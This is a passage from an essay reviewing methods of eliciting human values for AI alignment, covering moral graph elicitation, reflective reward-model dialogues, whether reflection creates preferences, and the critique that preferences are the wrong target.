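The researchers also report that 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, even if others had judged a different value wiser than theirs. But each participant saw only their own value and two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their own was in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers go further and treat the 89% as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, though someone can think the graph is fair and still prefer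 their own value.

Participants' feeling that a values card represents them is weak evidence that it does, because the cards are well-written, sympathetic accounts of what someone cares about, and many people might accept one based on somebody else's interview. When participants picked which values would be wise to apply to their chosen question, they picked cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any question, though the software had favoured cards similar to the participant's own. Giving some participants a stranger's card and asking how well it represented them would help to decide between these explanations.

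One published interview shows how a participant's view can get lost. She first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. Asked about her own life, she recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. She said that her faith had since matured and she was no longer pro-choice. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value maturing and reflecting. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

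The participant may well want a chatbot to treat a frightened girl in that way, but her first answer was about what the girl should do, and the winning value doesn't settle that question. Someone who is pro-choice could accept it just as readily. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because they designed their method to find the personal values that led to ideological statements. This also means that some of the agreement comes from setting aside the claims people disagree about.

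GPT-4 had even more influence over the comparisons. It chose which values might be wiser versions of others and wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A participant who said yes may have been judging the values or the story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody yet knows how much. One check would be to give half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction. If most of them also said yes, the arrow would be very weak evidence that participants considered one value wiser than the other.

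### A dialogue that becomes the reward model

The moral graph combines many people's values into one structure. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) instead built a separate reward model for each person, using a conversation with GPT-3.5.

In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully. The worker moved around a small grid of four orchards, each with a different owner, and could pick apples or collect rubbish. Participants saw a varied set of examples and explained their verdict on each. The language model then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might consider. Anyone whose view changed could revise their earlier answers.

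Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure of, using the formula

uncertainty = 1 − | P(respectful) − P(disrespectful) |

An example to which the model assigns a 55% probability of being respectful has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one at 95% has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the next question would be about the first. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and then labels new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful.

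In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine. Each dilemma was a pairwise comparison, whereas the farm study used yes-or-no verdicts on single examples. After the dialogue, participants in both studies labelled 50 new scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test each method and up to 30 to train ordinary neural networks.

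| Method | Labelled examples per person | Farm study | Self-driving car study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 (farm) or 6 (car) | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explained examples but no reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

(The farm figures are balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful behaviour equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.)

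The dialogue improved the language model's predictions in both studies. In the farm study, it also beat the networks while using far fewer examples. Pooling participants' data didn't help there because people meant very different things by "respect". One participant considered only whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, three others used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set of features. In the car study, where people agreed more, both networks easily beat the dialogue.

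Needing fewer examples did not save the participants time. The farm dialogue took 16 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 scenarios took under 14, so 30 labels would take about 8. In the car study, the dialogue took over 18 minutes, while 30 labels would take about 7 and produce a much more accurate model. People may have labelled faster because they had just been thinking about the subject, and a newer language model would probably make better use of the conversation than GPT-3.5 did.

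### Whether reflection uncovers a preference or produces one

The accuracy figures are also limited because participants labelled the test scenarios only after the dialogue. Suppose a woman first thinks that a respectful worker keeps to its own orchard, but decides that collecting rubbish matters too when the chatbot asks about it. Her labels then reward collecting rubbish, and the reward model predicts them correctly because its input includes the conversation. If the chatbot had suggested that leaving apples for others matters, she might have adopted that view instead, and the model would have been equally accurate. Its accuracy shows that it learned her final view, but not whether that view came from her or from the chatbot.

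Blair and colleagues' interviews suggest that this happened to some extent. They write that the chatbot's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect, and that several participants revised their first ideas. But the dialogue improved predictions about as much in the car study, where only one of the nine people went back to revise their answers, as in the farm study, where seven of the 21 did. This suggests a simpler benefit, that the dialogue helped people explain a view they already had. The evidence is weak because the car study had only nine participants.

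The order of the questions could matter as much as their content. If the woman thinks about ownership first, she may decide that respect means staying out of other people's orchards, and regard collecting a neighbour's rubbish as trespassing. If she thinks about the rubbish first, she may decide that respect means being helpful, and allow exceptions to the boundary. She could be content with either view. Yudkowsky faced the same problem in designing CEV, where the result may depend on whether the AI first works out what Fred would want if he knew more or what kind of person he wishes he were. He would let the AI try a second order if the first produced no agreement, but not search every possible order for an answer.

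Researchers could measure these effects by recording people's judgments before the interview, randomly varying the chatbot's suggestions and their order, and having a different interviewer question people again a month later. If people who had received different suggestions then agreed with each other more than at the start, reflection would seem to be uncovering something they shared. If each group had moved towards its own chatbot's suggestions and stayed there, the interview would have produced the difference between the groups. If everyone had gone back to their original judgments, the effects of reflection would not have lasted. Neither study followed people up in this way.

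A preference can be worth acting on even if reflection created it, and this may be true for the people who changed their minds in the kidney interviews. But *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by shaping what people want. One safeguard would be to tell people afterwards how the interview had steered them and ask whether they still hold the new view. Like Yudkowsky's limit for friends, this accepts a change only if the person readily agrees to it.

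### Whether preferences are the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better ways of eliciting preferences would not solve the underlying problem, because AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Part of the argument is that a preference records that someone ranks A above B but not why, so it gives little guidance about what they would choose in a new situation. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and the paper argues that a system should learn those values and reasons.

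They also argue that a score can't capture some choices, because neither option is better and the two aren't equal either. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither, without thinking the two are equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this. If such people split evenly when forced to choose, the model gives both options the same score and predicts that a small improvement to either will make more than half of them choose it.

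Aiming for informed preferences helps when people change their minds because they learned something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, since preferences also drift, or change because people decide to live differently or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, so choosing between the two requires some basis other than preference. They mention CEV as one attempt to go beyond actual preferences, but say it is far from clear how to put it into practice.

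Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, which for a chatbot means being a good assistant. A good assistant would help the would-be emigrant understand both options without pretending to know which is better. In their view, RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm rather than saying what they want for themselves. They don't object to fitted scores in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. They consider moral graph elicitation a step in the right direction because it makes the principles explicit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the critique, objecting to the use of idealised rational agents in place of a deep understanding of human values.

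The best answer to this argument is that someone has to set the standards, and people disagree about what makes a good assistant. Some ChatGPT users complained about its flattery, for example, while others missed it when it was gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide and that everyone affected should have a say. But people would then be expressing preferences about standards, so the same problems of framing, forced choices and pooling would arise. A defender of preferences can also account for the emigration example by saying that the person prefers an assistant that leaves the decision to them.

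Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that asking people which standard they can justify to each other is different from adding up what each of them likes. This difference is a reason not to treat the scores from a pooled fit as the goal. But comparisons can still provide evidence of how well a response meets a standard, and a good assistant must still learn what its user wants. If a company writes the standard, its users also need a way to object when it describes a "good assistant" they would not want.
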